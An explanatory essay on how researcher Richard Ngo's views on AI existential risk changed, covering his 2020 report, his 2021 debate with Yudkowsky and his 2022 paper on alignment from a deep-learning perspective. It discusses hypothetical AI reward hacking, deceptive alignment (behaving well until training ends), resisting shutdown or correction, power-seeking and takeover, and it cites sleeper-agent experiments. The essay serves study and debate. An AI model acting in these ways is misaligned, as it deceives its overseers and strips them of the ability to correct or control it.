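# How Richard Ngo's views on AI risk and the difficulty of alignment have changed since 2018

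## The starting point: DeepMind and the 2020 report on AGI safety

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who has worked since 2018 on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work humans do. He began at DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google owns, worked at OpenAI from 2021 to November 2024, and has been independent since then. His main subject is alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Some researchers think that a failure of alignment in a very capable system could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, either of which is called an existential catastrophe. Ngo's early work is almost entirely about the arguments for this risk. How strong he finds those arguments is a separate matter from how likely he thinks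 a catastrophe is, and from whether he thinks a single probability is worth stating.

Ngo defines AGI and alignment loosely. In a 2022 episode of the AXRP podcast, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he described AGI as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks because it has whatever general intelligence humans have. He admitted that nobody can yet spell out how general intelligence works. He used "aligned" to mean roughly "obedient", in that the system follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next one. He used "misaligned" to mean power-seeking. These definitions don't cover every case, since a system could ignore its instructions without wanting power, but they show that power-seeking was the failure that worried him.

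### From engineering to philosophy

Ngo studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge before becoming a research engineer at DeepMind. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he worked there with Jan Leike on early reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a system's behaviour to train it towards what they approve of. They tested the method on simple tasks, such as getting simulated robots to hop or find their way through mazes. Ngo recalled that hardly anyone at DeepMind worked on language, because the leadership believed that intelligence required experience of acting in an environment.

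Meanwhile, Ngo had started examining the reasoning behind the work, including what AGI means and what the arguments about existential risk rest on, and found that "everyone was more confused about this than I expected". He decided to leave DeepMind before he had an offer from OpenAI, and spent a year on a PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning, which by his account was barely a field. Then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recruited him as an in-house futurist. Ngo told Hsu this years later and may have tidied up the story, but it fits well with what he published in 2019.

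### Sorting the arguments in 2019

In early 2019 Ngo attended a conference on beneficial AGI organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. He had assumed that people who worried about AI were all describing facets of one idea, but talking to them changed his mind. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he separated six arguments, each of which a person could accept without accepting the others. He did not necessarily endorse them. He later added a note that his views had "shifted significantly" and that he now saw several of the six as parts of a single "second species" argument, which he set out in 2020.

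| Argument | Core claim | Ngo's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisers are dangerous | A superintelligence will act as if it maximises some utility function, and nobody can write one down that captures human values | Part of the second species argument |
| Target loading | Even if we knew exactly what we wanted, we don't know how to build an agent that tries to do it | Part of the second species argument |
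| Prosaic alignment | AIs built with familiar methods come to run the economy, competition punishes caution, and people lose the ability to correct them | Part of the second species argument |
| Human safety | No person or known institution would stay trustworthy with absolute power over very long periods | Not really an AI safety problem |
| Misuse and vulnerabilities | Even obedient AI could give people new weapons, stable totalitarian rule or huge projects with fatal bugs | No comment |
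| Large impacts | Weak version: AGI will matter at least as much as the industrial revolution. Strong version: humans become the second most intelligent species | Strong version is part of the second species argument |

Ngo treated the variety itself as evidence. He wrote that if a field keeps its conclusion while its reasons change, that is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning that people may be reasoning towards something they already want to believe. He thought this evidence was weak, and he also gave a counterargument, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Someone worrying about nuclear weapons before they existed might have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and would have been right to worry even though their thinking was rather muddled.

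A reader who had been in the field since its early days objected that its founders had held several of these concerns all along. Ngo replied that he was judging the field as a whole, from a newcomer's perspective. He saw less emphasis than before on AIs that improve themselves, for instance, and more on what happens as hardware scales up. Such shifts lowered his opinion of the original arguments only slightly, perhaps from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". He thought the AI safety community was "still confused about the very problem we are facing".

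The first argument in the table had some mathematical support, which Ngo challenged in February 2019 in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent that breaks the axioms can be exploited. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a little for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, inferred that strong enough optimisation would remove any such flaw a human could predict, so an advanced AI would look coherent to us. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that any behaviour maximises some utility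 function. Ngo sided with Shah but added complications.

The theorem concerns an agent's hypothetical preferences at one moment, whereas Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns behaviour that we observe over time. Applying the theorem to behaviour requires deciding what counts as an "outcome". If outcomes are entire histories of the universe, no behaviour is incoherent, because some utility function always assigns the highest utility to exactly those histories in which the agent did what it did. Ngo gives the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. On this definition, the traveller is coherent and simply prefers to make the round trip.

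Suppose instead that the outcomes are states of the world at an instant. The utility of a state s then has to satisfy

U(s) = v(s) + max over actions a of E[U(s′)],

where v(s) is a fixed value for the state itself and the second term is the expected utility of the next state, s′, if the agent acts as well as it can. Now the traveller does look foolish, having spent $150 to stand where it started. But this reading also rules out perfectly sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, and no single state of the world need contain enough information to settle whether that happened. Besides, the traveller never quite gets back to the same state: it is older, possibly sunburnt, and it remembers the trip.

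Ngo advised giving up on formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and using Shah's vaguer notion of "goal-directedness" instead. He later lost confidence in his two definitions, though he stood by the overall argument. Katja Grace defended a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts. She argued that agents have an incentive to repair incoherent preferences, that the processes that produce agents have an incentive to make them more coherent, and that coherent agents have some advantage in competition. That seems right, but it describes a tendency rather than a theorem, and the strength of the tendency depends on how people train and select AI systems, which Ngo had already turned to in 2020.

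### The second species argument

*AGI safety from first principles*, which Ngo published in September 2020, runs to about 15,000 words. He wrote it out of dissatisfaction: the early arguments fitted modern machine learning poorly, and the newer ones were scattered and brief. He had planned to summarise other people's arguments and ended up mostly with his own views. The underlying thought is simple. Humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets us run complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs overtake us at those things and don't want to obey us, we become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo defended the claim that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a "significant chance" (he attached no figure) that four things happen:

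1. We build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs are autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals are misaligned, aiming at outcomes we would reject and competing with our own goals.
4. They gain control of humanity's future.

To support the first premise, Ngo distinguished two ways of building capable AI. Engineers can optimise a system for each task separately, as they did with the game-playing programs of the time. Or they can train a system that learns broad cognitive skills and applies them to new tasks with little extra training, as OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 had begun to do. He expected the task-by-task method to work well where data is plentiful, perhaps for most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He did not expect it to produce a good chief executive any time soon, because that job depends on too much of the world and offers too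 few examples to learn from, and he thought systems that generalise would be able to do the job sooner.

Ngo saw little reason for AIs to stop at the human level. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and a neural network could be several orders of magnitude larger than a brain. An AI is also easy to copy, so one AGI would soon become a large group, whose members could share discoveries and improve the training of their successors. He used "superintelligent" to mean able to outperform all of humanity coordinating globally without help from other advanced AI. His doubts here were mild. General intelligence might have needed some peculiarity of our evolutionary past, such as a social arms race, but he thought researchers could recreate most such conditions in training. A shortage of computing power might also slow down AIs that redesign their successors.

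Ngo returned to his doubts of 2019 when he discussed the second premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo accepted this "instrumental convergence" but pointed out that it makes an AI dangerous only if the AI's final goals are big enough to benefit from power, and only if it follows the logic to extremes. When a reader brought up the standard story of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips, Ngo answered that the story doesn't explain what it means to give an AI a goal, which is the important part. If trainers reward a system for solving maths problems, it might develop the goal of getting them solved by any means possible, or only the goal of solving them by thinking. A person who wants to put a cup on a table, for example, will give up if doing so somehow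 requires world peace first.

Since nearly any behaviour fits some utility function, utility functions could not tell him which kind of system to expect. He listed six abilities instead, each a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
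- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice.
- **Coherence:** the whole system works towards the one plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts the plan as circumstances change.

Ngo rated a GPS navigator, one of his own examples, as consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion, and he thought it might have some of the other traits slightly. The list of traits helps explain why nobody is afraid of one. It compares routes and recalculates after a wrong turn, so it has limited forms of planning and flexibility, and its parts don't work against each other. But it has no model of itself, and it chooses routes only by how well they get the driver to the destination. It also has no way of discovering that more power would help it do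 that.

Ngo argued that whether an AGI would be more like the navigator or an ambitious person depends on its training, because intelligence does not produce agency unless training selects for it. He could imagine language models answering questions that no human can answer while having none of the six traits. He also cited Moravec's paradox, that what humans find hard is often easy for AI and vice versa, to suggest that the ability to do scientific research might be easier to build than desires. But he also saw reasons to expect agency. Training in a rich, open-ended environment rewards systems that strategise over long periods, and customers will find an assistant more useful if it can work out for itself how to achieve a broad aim. Goals can also extend beyond the setting that produced them, as when people care a great deal about what happens centuries from now, though evolution never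 selected them for it.

Ngo based the third premise on how machine learning works. Developers supply a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour, which he regarded as a crude tool for shaping an AI's motivations rather than as the AI's goal. Human desires are complex, and people often can't identify good behaviour reliably enough to reward it. Developers would also struggle to produce training data that separates the intended goal from others that would earn the same score. Seeking influence may also raise an AI's score during training, in which case training will strengthen that tendency. Looking inside the network might reveal the problem, but he expected that to be difficult. These difficulties don't make misalignment inevitable, since a highly agentic AI with the goal of staying subordinate to humans might never seek power. Ngo also conceded that his reasoning about AGI goals might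 have relied too much on anthropomorphism, though he did not see how anyone could reason about general intelligence without some.

The fourth premise is that misaligned AIs would prevail over humans. Ngo thought they could do so through superior intelligence, technology and coordination, depending on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly they restrict the systems' use, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically. Since people can influence all of these factors, he proposed that humans keep control through transparent systems and restricted uses until they have aligned AGIs that are better than humans at safety and governance research. He saw one reason for optimism in recursive improvement. An AGI that wanted to retrain itself into something smarter would first need to be sure that its goals would survive the process. Safety researchers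 are working on much the same problem and might solve it first.

### How sure he was

Because the premises form a chain, the chance that all four hold is P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3). In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked these factors but gave no numbers. He was "most confident in 1, then 4, then 3, then 2", and saw "room for reasonable disagreement on all of them". He was therefore least confident that AGIs will be agents with large-scale goals, a claim he thought in 2019 that the coherence theorems had failed to establish.

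He treated how likely the argument was to be right and how seriously to take it as separate questions. Borrowing an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that if we received a message from space that aliens would land within the century, it would make sense to prepare even if people doubted the message and doubted that the aliens were hostile. But he cautioned against using this to argue that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. He wrote that most safety researchers thought the chance was much higher, and that if it were that small, the field's concepts would probably be confused and need clarifying before anyone could make AI safer. By then he thought work on the arguments was more valuable and more neglected than technical safety research, which is why he had left technical research for the PhD. He thought the takeover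 scenarios had received more scrutiny than other accounts of AI risk but still had "big question marks surrounding some of the key premises". Overall, he judged the second species argument to be "a plausible argument which we should take very seriously".

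## The 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky

In his 2020 report, Ngo was least confident in the premise that advanced AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He debated it with Yudkowsky in text chats on Discord on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021. Yudkowsky thought that any AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would, by default, reason in a way that could cause one. Ngo was by then at OpenAI. Yudkowsky was at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and his colleague Nate Soares moderated. Ngo wrote summaries of both positions, and Yudkowsky corrected several of them. On 25 September Ngo shared a document about his own views, and Yudkowsky and others argued with it in the margins.

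MIRI began publishing the logs in November 2021 and describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Rob Bensinger edited the collection, *2021 MIRI Conversations*, which also includes debates with Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one argument as his main one, because he tends to spend his time on whatever the other person doubts. Ngo mostly doubted the link between intelligence and goals, so much of the discussion in the logs is about that link.

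### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have a system that could destroy the world if someone gave it more computing power. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to stop everyone else from doing that, which he calls a "pivotal act". His usual example was to build self-replicating, molecule-sized machines that would melt every GPU, the type of chip that developers use to train AI. He gave this example to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal, and said he had something easier to align in mind. He knew of no such act that humans could carry out unaided.

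He argued that an AI able to do this would have to be very good at consequentialist reasoning, the search for actions that bring about a given outcome. In his view, the danger comes from the task, however the machine works inside. He asked people to imagine a broken time machine, with no mind, that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. If killing the people who built it would lead to more paperclips, it will output actions that kill them.

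He thought training would tend to produce this kind of reasoning whether or not anyone wanted it. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score, finds patterns that help with many subproblems at once. You can't train a system to drive red cars very well and expect it to be unable to drive blue ones. Similarly, natural selection favored our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also build nuclear power plants.

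Soares used an analogy to explain why such an AI would resist correction. He compared a plan that reliably hits a narrow, distant target to a laser that refocuses in fog and redirects itself when it meets a mirror. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like putting up a mirror. We want the plan to overcome every obstacle except these. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and added that people at a workshop had spent several days trying to design a system that would let its operators switch it off, and that every suggestion had failed.

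Yudkowsky kept correcting Ngo's summaries when they made him sound like a fatalist. He said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, you could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. He claimed that safe designs don't come by default and that humanity was not on course to find them in time.

### Ngo's case

Ngo agreed from the start that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs seemed very difficult, but he hoped people wouldn't have to do it themselves, because AIs would be doing most of the work by then. In his September document, he noted that people once saw chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, yet it was mastered by an algorithm that is nearly useless for anything else. Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding took more flexible learning, but the systems that mastered them were still far from general. He expected AI to become superhuman in the same way at proving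 theorems, programming, many office jobs and many types of scientific research, well before it became dangerous.

Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine with" an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but he considered designing nanomachinery a different order of problem. An AI's success in pure mathematics therefore can't show which of the two views is right.

Ngo also argued that people are a misleading guide to AI. Our ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment, often in groups that rewarded seeking power. The genome carries so little knowledge that each person has to learn almost everything from scratch, which favours minds that cope with novelty. Evolution hardly selected us for science. He therefore thought it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. He imagined a system that is excellent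 at running experiments for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky thought limits of this kind were worth imposing but wouldn't make the system safe. He cited a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) but could handle passages of about 4,000.

Ngo found an AI that ended up valuing obedience just as plausible as one that ended up valuing paperclips. If its training data rewarded obedience, he expected its obedience to be about as strong as the human survival instinct, which people override but which is "a pretty good starting point". Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as our instinct to maximise our genetic fitness, an instinct we don't have. Ngo answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have pointed them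 directly at it. Yudkowsky replied that hard optimisation still gives you things that correlate with the target in training, rather than the target itself.

Most of Ngo's remaining worry was about AIs that learn mainly through open-ended reinforcement learning, pursuing broad aims in rich environments. He thought these were a long way off, because real-world feedback is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Before then, he expected a lot of progress from rewarding AIs for bounded tasks, probably with human feedback. Yudkowsky thought the environments would be much easier to make than AIs that could master them. He agreed that training on bounded tasks might help, but thought human feedback would contribute little or nothing.

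### Can an AI plan without having goals of its own?

Ngo gave the visual cortex, which recognises objects, as an example of impressive cognition without goals. He asked why a planning system couldn't also work without goals. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", since a plan is by definition a route to an outcome.

Ngo then drew a distinction that I think improved the debate, in the sense that both sides could work with it.

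Ngo distinguished an AI that describes the best plan for reaching some goal in a hypothetical situation from one that chooses what to say as a means of achieving its own goals. He thought the first does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner was a coherent idea and might be somewhat less dangerous. But he thought it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the kind of AI he feared, because someone could give it the real world as its hypothetical. He also argued that training a system on hypothetical problems wouldn't guarantee that it cared only about hypothetical problems.

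Ngo suggested that training might produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, especially if it only ever outputs a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky answered that 1% is lethal in a system that designs nanomachines. He said he could easily write a perfectly safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that the danger of a plan depends on how hard it was to find. This rebuts Ngo's figures, but it doesn't rule out that training could make the dangerous share far smaller, and neither of them had evidence about how small it could get.

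### An AI that designs nanotechnology

The disagreement is clearest in one example, in which a laboratory asks an AI to design molecular machines that assemble themselves into a computer. Ngo asked how this task differs from protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold had largely solved without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the question might be crucial, because if the tasks did not differ in kind, people could build nanotechnology with the next AlphaFold, and it would be as safe as the last one.

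Ngo suggested comparing how much extra reward the AI would get from modelling humans with how much it would get from becoming a better engineer. If modelling humans adds little reward, training is less likely to produce that ability. Yudkowsky again replied that humans developed nuclear power even though our ancestors gained nothing from it. Ngo thought the analogy held only because humans have to learn new goals in every generation.

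They came back to the example after Ngo shared his document. Yudkowsky said that inventing nanotechnology would mean discarding the generalisations behind earlier answers, finding new ways to represent the problem and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in areas where simulating a billion training examples is infeasible. He asked why something that powerful would not notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. Ngo found part of this "fairly persuasive" but expected people to get increasingly far by combining narrow systems, for example by training one to make up for a shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky replied that if you don't have enough data to train the first AI, you don't have enough to train another AI to generate it.

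Ngo expected that narrow systems, with people filling the gaps, would do much of the design work. Yudkowsky expected that the first AI to finish that work would have learned enough in the process to threaten its operators. Thinking through the steps made Ngo more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sudden jump. It also made him expect AGI to take longer, which would leave more time to do useful things with narrow AI.

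### Expected utility and the request for predictions

Expected utility theory was behind much of this. Ngo had argued in 2019 that its theorems don't tell us how real systems will behave. Yudkowsky thought that real minds work to the extent that they approximate the theory, whether or not they calculate expected utilities, because an agent that departs from it undermines its own goals. He expected that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would weigh outcomes by value and paths by likelihood, and divide its resources accordingly.

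Ngo asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. He thought a deep theory usually explains things that nobody had in mind when they came up with it, and he knew how easily clever people overrate a theory that fits the data they already have. Yudkowsky said that the theory's deep predictions tend to coincide with things people already know. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because it's obvious, but it could have been false. Similarly, he said, expected utility theory predicts that people who want money will look for ways around a regulation that stops them making it.

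Ngo said that most applications of the central limit theorem were new predictions from probability theory. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a prediction too, though he thought that would be cheating. He said there were only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and he would rather reason from them than pretend to know nothing. He also said he would be much more confident if this were thermodynamics. A reader of the logs later proposed new predictions about how bacteria manage energy, amino acids and other resources, but had seen no results that tested them.

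Yudkowsky was right that known facts can support a theory. But many theories of behaviour would predict the facts he offered, and we can infer little from them about how closely an early AGI will resemble the ideal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) still described the relevance of coherence theorems to future AI as contested, and found limited empirical evidence of goal-directedness in the systems of the time.

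Ngo thought Yudkowsky had made this mistake before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had stressed recursive self-improvement, but deep learning then made rapid progress without it. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed this, but he didn't think it refuted his argument. He thought self-improvement would still matter once AI was smart enough, and that something simpler had happened first. Ngo replied that anyone who predicts a development also assumes that no other will come first, and Yudkowsky accepted that such assumptions should be stated explicitly.

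### How suddenly capabilities arrive

Ngo thought culture explained most of the vast gap in capability between humans and chimpanzees, which looks like evidence that intelligence can increase suddenly. He doubted that the underlying algorithms had changed much, since the brains are so similar and the species separated fairly recently. Once people could pass on what they had learned, evolution strongly favoured those who were good at learning and using it. In his view, AIs won't get the same boost later because they learn from human culture from the beginning.

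Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that other skills might have a similar effect. If an AI makes fewer mistakes per step, it can follow much longer chains of reasoning. For example, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky argued more generally that the history of AI looks smooth only because we don't know it yet. He expected it to have its own thresholds, though not necessarily the same ones as human history.

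Ngo replied that people would do whatever AIs couldn't, which should smooth out AI's effects, whereas early humans had no smarter species to help them. Yudkowsky partly agreed, and this was one reason he expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it could bypass the human economy. He expected companies to take the easy profits from doing one new thing and stop there. He thought the period between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world would probably last less than five years.

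Ngo and Yudkowsky also looked for a test on which they would predict different results. Ngo argued that narrow AI would do science better than a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence before AGI arrived. He thought that person's brain was so similar to Einstein's that it would be odd for AI to get stuck in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky thought it would get stuck below the 10th percentile. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's, but Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook and that rearranging other people's sentences isn't science. Yudkowsky also had a low opinion of much published research, so even well-reviewed papers by an AI might not have changed his mind. Ngo said this was not unreasonable but made it harder to find a test.

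### How governments would react

Ngo thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought it plausible, though not likely, that they would match the effort on climate change. He expected the case for action to become much stronger as people saw real examples of misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's best guess was that governments would do roughly nothing, as they had about the mortgage crisis before anyone defaulted. The most he could hope for was something like the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war, and he doubted that today's governments could repeat even that.

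Each found support for his view in governments' responses to COVID. Yudkowsky brought up American regulators who stopped hospitals from using their own tests. Ngo brought up the lockdowns, which showed that governments will sometimes make enormous sacrifices to avoid a danger, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen them. But he called the lesson Ngo drew "absurdly optimistic", and Ngo said that Yudkowsky was picking out the pessimistic interpretations.

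Ngo's document had also compared controls on AI with the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought this was hopeless, because almost everyone hated chemical weapons and nobody was getting rich from the factories, whereas a ban on AI would probably require military threats against allies. Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban, and added that the Soviet Union had built a huge biological weapons programme after signing the treaty. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, including lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. He guessed that replacing it would take the world more than two years but less than ten. This made Yudkowsky somewhat less pessimistic. He now thought controls might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, at least until other countries built their own supply chains.

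Ngo later remarked that someone with Yudkowsky's outlook in the 1930s would have called the actual history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well. He added that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war, and that AGI was almost the only thing he was this pessimistic about.

### What changed for Ngo

In March 2022 Ngo told Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that he and Yudkowsky agreed far more than it appears from the logs of their debate. He accepted that there is something fundamentally dangerous about intelligence. In his view, a capable AI has to work out intermediate steps towards a goal, and we want it to reason this way about everything in the world except us. That exception becomes less natural as the AI gets more capable. We also want it to think in broad abstractions about everything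 except its own goals, which we'd like to stay small.

Ngo still doubted that reasoning from the limit of perfect rationality tells us much about the first AIs to overtake humans. He compared it to designing a train by asking what happens as it approaches the speed of light. Filan objected that if he could think of a reason to treat people as tools, a smarter AI could think of it too. Ngo answered that thinking of the reason doesn't mean the AI would want to act on it. He said that breeding dogs in theory gives them an incentive to take over the world, but it hasn't pushed their motivations in that direction. Filan also worried that an AI good enough to do safety research would need to plan well and understand people, and that those abilities might be enough to make it dangerous. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to simply tell an AI to go off and solve alignment.

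Ngo thought "pivotal act" was a slightly misleading term, because the world might just deal with the problem as it came to understand it, through AI-assisted research and controls like those on uranium enrichment. But he couldn't name a specific proposal he thought would work at the time.

Ngo said the debate changed his mind in two main ways. Explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky showed him how much detail they lacked, and he had started working on a research agenda to fill in that detail. He also realized he had underestimated how far Yudkowsky's views on intelligence, agency and self-improvement rest on a few deep ideas that are hard to separate. He, Shah and others had tried to find a precise argument about utility functions in Yudkowsky's writing and "basically failed". Ngo came to believe that no such argument was possible with the existing theory, and that Yudkowsky was using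 utility functions to point towards a better theory that nobody has yet.

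## From the 2022 deep learning paper to independent research after OpenAI

Ngo's next major work after the debate with Yudkowsky was *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which started from how developers train AI systems. He wrote it at OpenAI with Lawrence Chan of UC Berkeley and Sören Mindermann of Oxford. They released the first version in August 2022 and kept revising it as new evidence came in. They complained that most earlier writing on AI risk relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and that the rest discussed deep learning very informally. They put Ngo's 2020 report in the informal group. Yudkowsky's argument that smarter agents become more rational, and so won't keep their goals small, appears only in an endnote.

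"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" assumes that developers build AGI by training a large neural network to predict data, then fine-tuning it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a wide range of computer-based tasks. For simplicity, it also assumes that training ends before people start using the system. It argues that a model trained this way could cheat when nobody would notice, learn goals its developers didn't intend, and seek power to achieve them.

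### One model through three stages

Trainers reward a hypothetical AI scientist for new findings. They can't check everything, so it sometimes earns the most reward by falsifying data, or by trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. This is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. At first the cheating is crude, and the trainers catch and penalise it.

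Meanwhile, the model is learning that it is an AI, what its trainers look for and what they tend to miss. Training favours this situational awareness because a model usually gives better honest answers when it understands what people want and what it can do. But the same awareness lets it behave well most of the time and cheat only where it predicts that nobody will find out. When the trainers stop seeing cheating, they can't tell whether their penalties have made the model honest or just more careful not to get caught.

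In the second stage, the model acquires goals. Under the behavioural definition Ngo and his co-authors used, a model plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They expected training to instil the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. "Make true discoveries" is one candidate, but "convince the reviewers" gets more reward whenever the reviewers are wrong. "Make the recorded score as high as possible" gets reward whatever the reviewers believe. "Get more computing power" helps with almost every project, so training might reinforce it by accident.

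These goals may extend well beyond the training tasks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, so it had apparently learned something more general than it was taught. The AI scientist might likewise keep pursuing computing power for years and in new situations. It might also learn to value honesty, but if its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a strong drive for resources could lead it to strategies that it considers honest and we don't.

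The third stage is power-seeking. Instrumental convergence, which Ngo had accepted in 2020, gives the model a reason to seek resources and influence. During training, the best way to get them later is to score well, because people are more likely to trust a high-scoring model and use it widely. High scores also make training less likely to change the model's goals, since training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

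Suppose the trainers' reward function, R\*, favours action a\*, but the model has learned a different function, R, which favours action b. If the model looks only one step ahead, it does b, loses reward, and training changes it until it does a\*. If it plans far enough ahead, it does a\* until training ends, which keeps R intact, and then switches to b. This is called deceptive alignment. The AI scientist would write honest papers throughout its training, and its developers would release thousands of copies, which could then start gathering computing power and evading human control.

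The paper outlines two ways this could end. AI assistants might gradually take over decisions until they effectively run large organisations, or AIs might design new weapons and use them to extort or attack people. The first is closer to the takeover scenario Ngo later favoured.

### Evidence and conjecture

The evidence for reward hacking is solid. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, and it learned instead to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The evidence for situational awareness improved after the first version of the paper. Ngo and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own technical details. They also gave it the openings of ten CNN articles and asked whether each could have been in its training data, and it got all ten right. When they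 removed the dates, it made one mistake and gave three ambiguous answers. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have told GPT-4 where its training data ended. Telling old news from recent news is also much easier than telling a realistic test from real use.

The argument about goals relies more on conjecture. In a simple game where keys were scarce, an agent learned to collect keys and open boxes. When researchers made keys plentiful, it went on collecting far more than it could use. This shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal, but it provides little evidence about goals that span years. The authors considered it an open question to what extent existing models had internal goals, and argued only that such goals would become much more extensive.

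They cited a theorem on power-seeking by Alex Turner and colleagues, who defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. Turner's group proved that, in many environments, agents acting optimally for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards situations with more power. Later work extended this to some less-than-optimal agents. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so the theorem can't be used to determine which goals a real model will have.

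A later version of the paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a certain date and badly after it. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that deception can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it, because the researchers trained the models to deceive. Ngo and his co-authors described their own work as "pre-formal" and many of its concepts as abstract and informal.

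One reviewer objected that the paper's account of goals doesn't explain why they would lead to catastrophe. A good father wants money for his children, but not unlimited money, and an AI that runs a company might similarly want to run it well without wanting to run the world. The reviewer thought the paper needed a theory of why modest goals would grow into insatiable ones. This seems right. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French is an example of a goal that generalised, but the goal was obedience. Still, an AI with a modest goal would have a reason to deceive its trainers if it expected them to remove that goal.

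In 2025 Owain Evans and his collaborators described "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Ngo called Evans's research on this "very interesting" on Manifold. It supports the 2022 paper's claim that training can generalise far beyond its subject, but not the claim that models form long-term plans.

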